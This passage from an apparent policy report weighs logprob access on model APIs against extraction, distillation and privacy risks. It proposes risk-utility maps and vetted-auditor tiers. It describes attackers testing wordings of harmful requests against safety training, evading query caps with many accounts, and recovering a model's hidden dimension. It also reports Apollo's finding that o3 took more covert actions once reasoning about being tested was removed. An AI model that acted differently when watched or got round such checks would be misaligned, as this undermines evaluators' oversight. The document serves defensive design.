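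Restricting the sampling settings can also limit extraction. In a separate test on web text, the researchers fixed sampling to the 40 most likely tokens. The share of extractable passages leveled off at about 1.5%, even with 100,000 attempts, because a passage containing a token outside the top 40 could never be generated.

Differentially private training helped less consistently. It reduced extraction from GPT-2 fine-tuned on Enron emails, but lowering ε further didn't reduce extraction by several orders of magnitude. The effect was weakest for sequences of only 10 tokens. Some text that was never in the training data was also easy to extract, and limiting the influence of training records can't prevent that.

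### Budgets and multiple accounts

A provider could give each account its own budget. Bach describes two ways to keep a user within a total ε: capping the number of answers, which he calls arbitrary, or using half of the remaining budget on each answer, so that it never runs out. But with a total of 1, the tenth answer under the second method would have an ε of about 0.001, and a count would typically be wrong by about 1,400.

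Bach warns that attackers may try to refresh their budgets under either rule. On a model API, they could open another account. If each account has a budget of 1, someone with 1,000 accounts has a total budget of up to 1,000, as do 1,000 customers who share their answers. Liu and colleagues also assume that a provider can trace queries to individuals when they recommend limits on API access.

A cap on queries per account might do little to prevent distillation. The distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported in February averaged only about 670 exchanges per account. Some accounts probably sent many more, but a cap of 1,000 would not have restricted an account with average use.

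A single budget for the whole service would limit what users could learn by combining their answers, but honest customers would soon use it up. A malicious user could also exhaust it to cut everyone else off.

Query limits can still slow attackers, though they offer no formal guarantee. When an API accepted logit bias and returned five logprobs, finding a hidden dimension of 4,096 took about 4 million queries. At 10,000 queries a day, one account would need 400 days, though 400 accounts could finish in a day. Under the same limit, a company with a million complaints to classify would have to wait 100 days. A provider could raise the limit for customers whose identity it has checked, and the checks would also make it harder for an attacker to get each extra account.

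### The privacy cost of pooling query logs

To limit queries per person instead of per account, the provider has to work out which accounts belong to the same person. Payment details and IP addresses help, but attackers can vary both. Comparing prompts across accounts could reveal coordination that payment details and IP addresses don't, but the provider would have to keep a searchable collection of customers' prompts, which may include medical questions, unpublished code and other people's complaints.

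Pooling logs between companies would help catch someone who spreads queries over several services that host the same model, but it would expose customers' prompts to more people and give hackers another target. The companies could exchange a cryptographic fingerprint of each prompt instead of its text. This would let them match identical prompts, but an attacker could avoid a match by changing one word.

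Gaikwad's AlignDP applies differential privacy to records of how people use a model. It randomly flips bits in common entries and withholds rare ones. By Gaikwad's formula, flipping each bit with probability 0.25 gives an ε of about 1.1 per report. In a small simulation with 20 categories per field, the method recovered the frequencies of common categories and hid the rare ones.

Such summaries could show a provider how common a type of request is without exposing individual prompts. But they wouldn't show which accounts are working together, and a coordinated attack might well be among the rare patterns that the method hides. The noise also averages out over repeated queries. After 50 queries in the simulation, the estimated ranking of common categories had a correlation of 0.99 with the true one.

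A provider can reduce the exposure by first using payment and connection data to find groups of suspicious accounts, comparing prompts only within those groups, and deleting all other prompts after a short period. This would miss a careful attacker whose accounts share no payment or connection data, because their prompts would never be compared.

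## Choosing a setting: risk–utility curves and tiers of access

Suppression, rounding, noise and query limits can all be mild or severe, so a provider has to choose how much protection to apply. Statistical agencies can compare their options by plotting each one's risk against its usefulness. A provider can do the same, but it needs a separate plot for each threat. It can also give different users different settings.

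### How an agency compares releases

*Disclosure Risk vs. Data Utility* (Duncan, Keller-McNulty and Stokes, 2001) describes a chart called the R-U confidentiality map. It plots each possible release by its usefulness on the horizontal axis and its disclosure risk on the vertical axis. The points trace a curve as the agency releasing the data strengthens the protection. The agency can discard any release if another is both more useful and less risky. It then sets a limit on risk and picks the most useful release below it.

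In their simplest example, the agency adds noise with variance λ² to n numbers whose own variance is σ². An honest user wants the average of the numbers, and an intruder wants one person's number. Both measures are the reciprocal of a mean squared error:

utility = n / (σ² + λ²)

risk = 1 / λ²

With n = 200 and σ² = 1, the utility is 200 without noise. If the agency won't accept a risk above 5, a noise variance of 0.21 is enough, and the utility falls to 165. The risk formula assumes that the intruder knows which published record belongs to the target. An intruder who doesn't know that has to guess the average, which gives a risk of about 1, so the agency needs no noise.

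Duncan and colleagues then used real data from the National Center for Education Statistics, a US agency, on the household incomes of part-time private school teachers. Their risk limit required an intruder's typical error to be at least $5,000. For an intruder who knew that the target had the highest income in the sample, but not that it was $95,200, adding noise with a standard deviation of about $4,600 met the limit and kept 89% of the data's utility for estimating the average income.

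No amount of noise met the limit for the lowest income, $2,000. The method replaced negative incomes with zero, so an intruder's guess could be too low by at most $2,000. For a target at the 99th percentile, doubling the noise variance only for incomes above $35,000 preserved more utility at the same risk than adding equal noise to all incomes. The paper presents these results as a demonstration and doesn't describe an actual release decision.

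A curve can also show when extra protection stops being worthwhile. Duncan and colleagues plotted results from an earlier experiment in which an attacker tried to match 771 unusual households to noisy records from a US housing survey. Raising the noise variance from 0.23 times to 9 times the variance of the data reduced utility from 0.81 to 0.10, but the share of correct matches fell only slightly.

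### What sampled text already reveals

Withholding logprobs doesn't reduce the risk to zero, because users can still estimate probabilities by counting answers. With 1,000 answers, the standard error for a probability of 0.3 is

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 1,000) ≈ 0.014

The provider should therefore count as risk only what logprobs add to this.

One way to measure the addition is to ask how many samples a logprob is worth. Rounding a logprob to one decimal place leaves an error with a standard deviation of about 0.029. For a token with probability p, a user who counts answers needs about

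n = 1,200 × (1 − p) / p

samples to do equally well. For the running example, this gives:

| Token | Probability | Samples worth one rounded logprob |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.62 | 740 |
| No | 0.31 | 2,700 |
| Maybe | 0.04 | 29,000 |
| Unsure | 0.01 | 119,000 |
| One obscure token | 0.00002 | 60 million |

Hiding the logprobs of Yes and No therefore gives little protection against a determined user, while hiding those of rare tokens gives a lot. The number of prompts an attack needs also matters. Someone comparing two prompts can feasibly collect a few thousand answers to each, but someone who needs logits for 4,100 prompts would have to collect about 11 million answers, even if every token of interest were as common as No.

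The baseline is lower if the provider samples at a fixed low temperature or removes unlikely tokens before sampling, because the counts then reflect the adjusted distribution.

### A small map for an API

The attacker in this comparison is testing two wordings of a harmful request, with compliance rates of 1% and 1.2%. The honest user is a developer who wants to learn the odds of Yes against No in the running example from a single request. The table shows five settings, using the same two-standard-error test for the attacker as before. The third column gives the risk, measured against what the attacker could do with text alone.

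| What the API returns | Attacker's queries per wording | Speed-up over counting answers | Developer's typical error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| text only | 22,000 | none | no estimate from one answer |
| probabilities rounded to 0.01 | 22,000 | none | 0.01 |
| logprobs with noise (standard deviation 0.5) | 60 | 360 times | 0.7 |
| logprobs rounded to 0.1 | 1 | 22,000 times | 0.04 |
| exact logprobs | 1 | 22,000 times | 0 |

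Rounded probabilities don't help the attacker here because 1% and 1.2% both round to 0.01. They are as safe as text alone and more useful, and they are both safer and more useful than adding noise, so the provider can discard those two options. It can also discard rounded logprobs, which are as risky as exact ones and less accurate. Only rounded probabilities and exact logprobs remain, and almost any limit on the attacker's speed-up would rule out exact logprobs.

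The effects of rounding and noise depend on the user and the attacker. For a researcher calculating perplexity, rounding turns the probabilities of rare tokens into zero, while noise largely averages out over a long text. An attacker with two wordings that already succeed 30% and 31% of the time can still tell them apart after rounding.

### Good answers or usable probabilities

Boyle and colleagues tested whether noise conceals the hidden dimension and how much it reduces usefulness. The table compares two of their defenses on Mistral-7B. One adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to a random quarter of the logits. The other first applies softplus, which preserves the order of the tokens, and then adds the same kind of noise. Top-50 agreement is the share of the original 50 most likely tokens that remain in the top 50 after the logits are altered.

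| Measure | No defense | Gaussian noise | Softplus, then Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU accuracy | 57.78% | 55.28% | 56.55% |
| Perplexity of generated text | 3.40 | 3.58 | 3.37 |
| Total variation distance | 0 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| KL divergence | 0 | 0.12 | 3.27 |
| Top-50 agreement | 100% | 85% | 94% |

Both defenses stopped the attacks that the researchers tried on them. Which one preserves more utility depends on whether utility means good answers or usable logprobs. Softplus with noise lowers the MMLU score by 1.2 points, compared with 2.5 for the other defense, but it distorts the probabilities far more.

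Nearly all of this distortion comes from the softplus step. Even without noise, that step produces a total variation distance of 0.48 and a KL divergence of 3.22, while MMLU accuracy stays at 57.78%. For large positive logits, the method's random factor of 1 to 4 acts like a lower temperature. If the leading logits in the running example are large, a factor of 2 raises the probability of Yes from 0.62 to about 0.80, and a factor of 4 raises it to about 0.94. The developer doesn't know the factor, so they can't tell whether 0.94 reflects strong confidence or a large factor.

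Softplus also erases differences among unlikely tokens. After softplus and softmax, a token's probability is proportional to

1 + exp(αz)

where z is its logit and α is the random factor. Tokens with very negative logits all get a weight close to 1, however much they differed before.

The perplexity results probably overstate how well softplus would perform in ordinary use. Boyle and colleagues gave the model 500 news-style passages, had it continue each one for 100 tokens, and scored the text with a larger model. They generated the text at a temperature of 0.1, which makes the model choose its top token almost every time, so a defense that preserves the order of tokens does little harm. At a temperature of 1, the same change to the distribution would alter much more of the text.

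The loss of utility from noise also varies between models. The plain Gaussian noise raised Mistral's perplexity by 5%, but GPT-2's by 64%, from 19.34 to 31.63. A provider would need to measure the loss on its own model.

Raising half of the logits by 2 also stopped the attack, but this defense is easy to discard because it reduced MMLU accuracy to 49.28% and did worse than the Gaussian noise on every measure in the table.

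### Adding noise only to the reported values

The provider can avoid the loss of answer quality by adding noise only to the reported logprobs and leaving the model's choice of words unchanged. Softplus would then lose its main advantage, so plain Gaussian noise would be the better of the two.

A user could work out the true probabilities of common tokens by sampling many answers and counting how often each token appears, so adding noise to those probabilities would protect almost nothing. The provider could report the probabilities of the few most likely tokens accurately and add noise only to the rest.

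That would help classifiers a great deal. With Gaussian noise on a random quarter of all tokens, each label has a one-in-four chance of an error that typically multiplies or divides its odds by 2.7. At the running example's true odds of 2 to 1, the reported logprobs would put No ahead of Yes for about 11% of prompts. If repeating a prompt produces the same noise, the developer can't correct the mistake by asking again.

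### A separate curve for each threat

Even for a single threat, the curve depends on the attacker's method. Nie and colleagues trained student models on the top K logits of their math model and varied K from 1 to 100. With the simplest method, the KL divergence from the teacher fell steadily as K rose, from 3.15 to 0.69. A better method also used the order of the visible tokens and the fact that hidden tokens must score lower. With that method, the divergence was 0.36 at K = 10 and slightly higher, 0.40, at K = 100. A provider has to assume that the attacker uses the better method, and on that curve raising K from 10 to 100 adds no risk.

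The top 20 logits also recovered much of the distribution of another model family. Nie and colleagues fine-tuned two Llama models and measured how much of the gap between teacher and student was closed by access to the top 20 logits and by access to all of them. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the top 20 closed 54% of the gap and full logits closed 77%. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the figures were 40% and 60%.

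Exact recovery follows a very different curve. In the seven open-weight models that Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) studied in *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes*, the visible values determined the whole distribution only when K was larger than the hidden dimension, and recovery was then exact. A model with a hidden dimension of 4,096 reaches that threshold at K = 4,097, so increasing K from 20 to 100 brings an outsider hardly any closer to exact recovery.

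They also showed why students trained on a top-K list can diverge from the teacher. If the student sees only probabilities rescaled to add up to 1, it can't learn from them how much probability belongs to the hidden tokens. Also training on the actual next words reduced the gap about fourfold but didn't close it.

All of these results concern the distribution, and matching it closely is a poor guide to whether a student has learned a skill. Nie and colleagues measured skill under different kinds of access, but they didn't vary K. The table gives one measured curve for each threat and some of the questions the curve leaves open.

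| Threat | What researchers varied | What the curve leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the hidden dimension | strength of noise (Boyle and colleagues) | attacks with millions of prompts |
| Recovering a distribution | K from 1 to 100 (Nie and colleagues) | rounding and temperature |
| Copying an ability | top-K, full logits or text (Nie and colleagues) | other values of K, large models |
| Recovering a hidden prompt | 0, 1, 5, 25 or all logits (Skapars and colleagues) | long prompts, attackers without the weights |
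| Detecting training data | all, top-3, rounded or no probabilities (Shokri and colleagues) | large language models |
| Getting past safety training | all scores, one score or none (Ilyas and colleagues) | language models, since the test used images |

A provider shouldn't combine these risks into one score, because the same change can affect them very differently. Calculating logprobs before applying logit bias makes the last layer much harder to recover but hardly slows someone who is testing wordings of a harmful request. Rounding probabilities to 0.01 does slow that person, at least while the model nearly always refuses. It is safer to set a limit for each threat and find settings that meet them all. Duncan and colleagues similarly warn agencies not to rely on a single map, since intruders have different targets and strategies.

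Some uses will fail under any setting that meets every limit. For example, tracking refusal signals requires logprobs for about 100 chosen tokens, which a safe public setting is unlikely to include. The provider can then give some users a different setting.

### Trusted people in controlled settings

Statistical agencies often decide what to release by considering who will use the data and where, as well as what the data contain. Many use a framework called the Five Safes, which covers people, projects, settings, data and outputs. The first three are management questions and the last two are statistical. According to the Five Safes website, an agency has to judge all five together.

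A public-use file is at one extreme. The agency can't control who downloads it or why, so all the protection has to be in the data. A secure research centre, where researchers analyze detailed data while the owner keeps control of it, is at the other extreme. UK Data Service's *What is the Five Safes framework* describes one such centre, the Secure Lab, where data owners approve each project, trained researchers work in a controlled environment, and staff check results before releasing them.

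The Australian Bureau of Statistics used the same framework to choose the protection in TableBuilder, according to Bailie and Chien. The bureau considered all five parts, adjusted the noise to the dataset and how people would use it, and gave riskier cells more protection.

An ordinary model API is like a public-use file, since almost anyone can open an account. A provider could run a second endpoint for vetted auditors that works more like a secure centre:

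| Part | Secure research centre | Endpoint for vetted auditors |
|---|---|---|
| People | trained and authorized researchers | auditors whose identity and security the provider has checked |
| Projects | approved studies for the public good | a stated test, with a list of the tokens it needs |
| Settings | a controlled computer environment | temporary accounts on a separate endpoint |
| Data | records treated to reduce risk | no customer data or hidden prompts in the context |
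| Outputs | results that staff have checked | published scores instead of raw logprobs |

Fixing the list of tokens would provide much of the protection. If an auditor always receives logits for the same 100 tokens, the table of results has only 100 rows, so its rank can't exceed 100, and even millions of prompts wouldn't reveal a hidden dimension of 4,096. If the auditor could change the list with every request, 41 requests per prompt would cover the 4,097 tokens needed to find it.

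Tiers of access are harder to combine with differential privacy. Bailie and Chien note that the original form of differential privacy requires giving trusted users the same noisy answers as everyone else, because two different noisy versions of one number reveal more than either does alone.

Noise generated from a secret key causes less trouble. An auditor with the exact logprobs for a prompt can subtract them from the public ones to find that prompt's noise, but can't use it to predict the noise for any other prompt. A leak would therefore expose only the prompts the auditor had tested.

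### What the EU code and researchers ask for

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is a set of commitments on general-purpose AI (GPAI) that companies can sign to show they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission says the code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models.

Companies that sign the code promise adequate access to the teams that test their models for systemic risks, such as loss of human control or help with biological weapons. This includes access to logits, activations and gradients "as appropriate", and to the model version with the fewest safety restrictions. The companies also agree to allow enough time for testing, and the code gives at least 20 business days as suitable for most tests. They must consider and protect against the security risks of deeper access.

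The words "as appropriate" allow a company to argue that a particular test doesn't need logits. The code also doesn't specify how many logprobs an evaluator should get or how precise they should be.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, try to make the wording more concrete by defining three levels of access:

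1. At the first level, evaluators see only the model's outputs, sometimes including its reasoning, and get little information about how the company built it. This might suit a minor update.
2. At the second level, they also get logprobs, logits, some internal activations and the ability to fine-tune the model. This might suit a model that is significantly more capable than the last one.
3. At the third level, they get full access to activations and gradients. This might suit a major advance, or a case where the decision to release the model depends on the results.

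They argue that logprobs make evaluations more accurate because evaluators can measure probabilities directly instead of estimating them from samples. Suppose an evaluator asks 100 questions, and the model has a 0.3 probability of giving a harmful one-word answer to each. With one sample per question, the estimated rate of harmful answers has a standard error of about 0.046. The evaluator would need four samples per question to halve that error, whereas logprobs eliminate it. The advantage is smaller for long answers and for models that reason before they reply.

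Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the organization AVERI, recommends more access. Its minimum for outside evaluators includes the model's raw reasoning, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safety restrictions, and activations. It also proposes parity, meaning outside evaluators should get access equivalent to what the company's own testers used, unless the company can show that the evaluators don't need it.

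Logprobs are not on Apollo's minimum list, perhaps because they don't solve the problem that concerns it most, which is that some models behave better when they recognize that they are being tested. In Apollo's work with OpenAI, removing reasoning about being tested from o3 raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%. Logprobs collected during a test would measure a model's behavior in that test precisely, but they could be a poor guide to its behavior elsewhere. Apollo evaluates models for AI companies, so it would benefit from the access it recommends, but the o3 result supports its argument.

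### Cost, choice of auditors and leaks

Vetting takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies may lack people with the right experience, or those people may be busy. They suggest using standard terms to shorten negotiations, and appointing one person to manage each evaluation. Logprobs should take less work to provide than activations or fine-tuning, because some APIs already have the software to return them.

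Logprobs could also help evaluators, who often have little time, finish more tests by reducing the number of samples they need. Outside evaluators had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues.

A more serious objection is that providers choose who audits them, so they can favor evaluators they expect to be lenient. The code does require an external evaluator to be financially and operationally independent of the provider, have relevant expertise and agree to protect confidential information. But a provider can go without one if its model is similar to, or safer than, a model already judged safe, or if an early search finds nobody qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risks.

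The European Commission can now seek access beyond the limits that APIs place on logprobs. A regulation that took effect on August 10, 2026 sets out how the Commission evaluates models and appoints independent experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The text on EUR-Lex allows the Commission to request access through APIs, internal access, or the model's source code and weights. Anyone who can run the model from its weights can calculate every logprob. This power is for official investigations and doesn't give independent researchers a right to access.

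Providers' most natural objection is the risk of leaks. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) explains their reluctance to grant deep access by the tension between outside scrutiny and security. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators could use logprobs to work out a model's hidden dimension, and that an evaluator who works with several companies' models might carry knowledge from one company to another. Their remedies include confidentiality agreements, accounts that expire automatically, records of each evaluator's activity, and access limited to what the task requires.

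The danger from logprobs alone is modest, since researchers have found no immediate practical use for a stolen last layer. Charnock and colleagues put logprobs in the same access level as fine-tuning, which can produce a model that helps with dangerous tasks. A provider that considers fine-tuning too risky could still offer logprobs without it.

Preventing leaks can conflict with protecting the evaluator. Under the code, companies may not store or analyze the inputs and outputs of external tests without permission. A provider therefore can't rely on reading an auditor's prompts to check for misuse and needs rules that don't require it, such as a fixed list of tokens and a cap on the number of requests.

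The code covers tests for systemic risks, so it doesn't help a customer who suspects that a provider has secretly changed its model, or a linguist who needs perplexities. A provider could offer them a middle tier with an identity check, a fixed request limit and logprobs for text they supply. If the provider published the entry requirements and accepted everyone who met them, it couldn't reject researchers for conclusions it expected to dislike.
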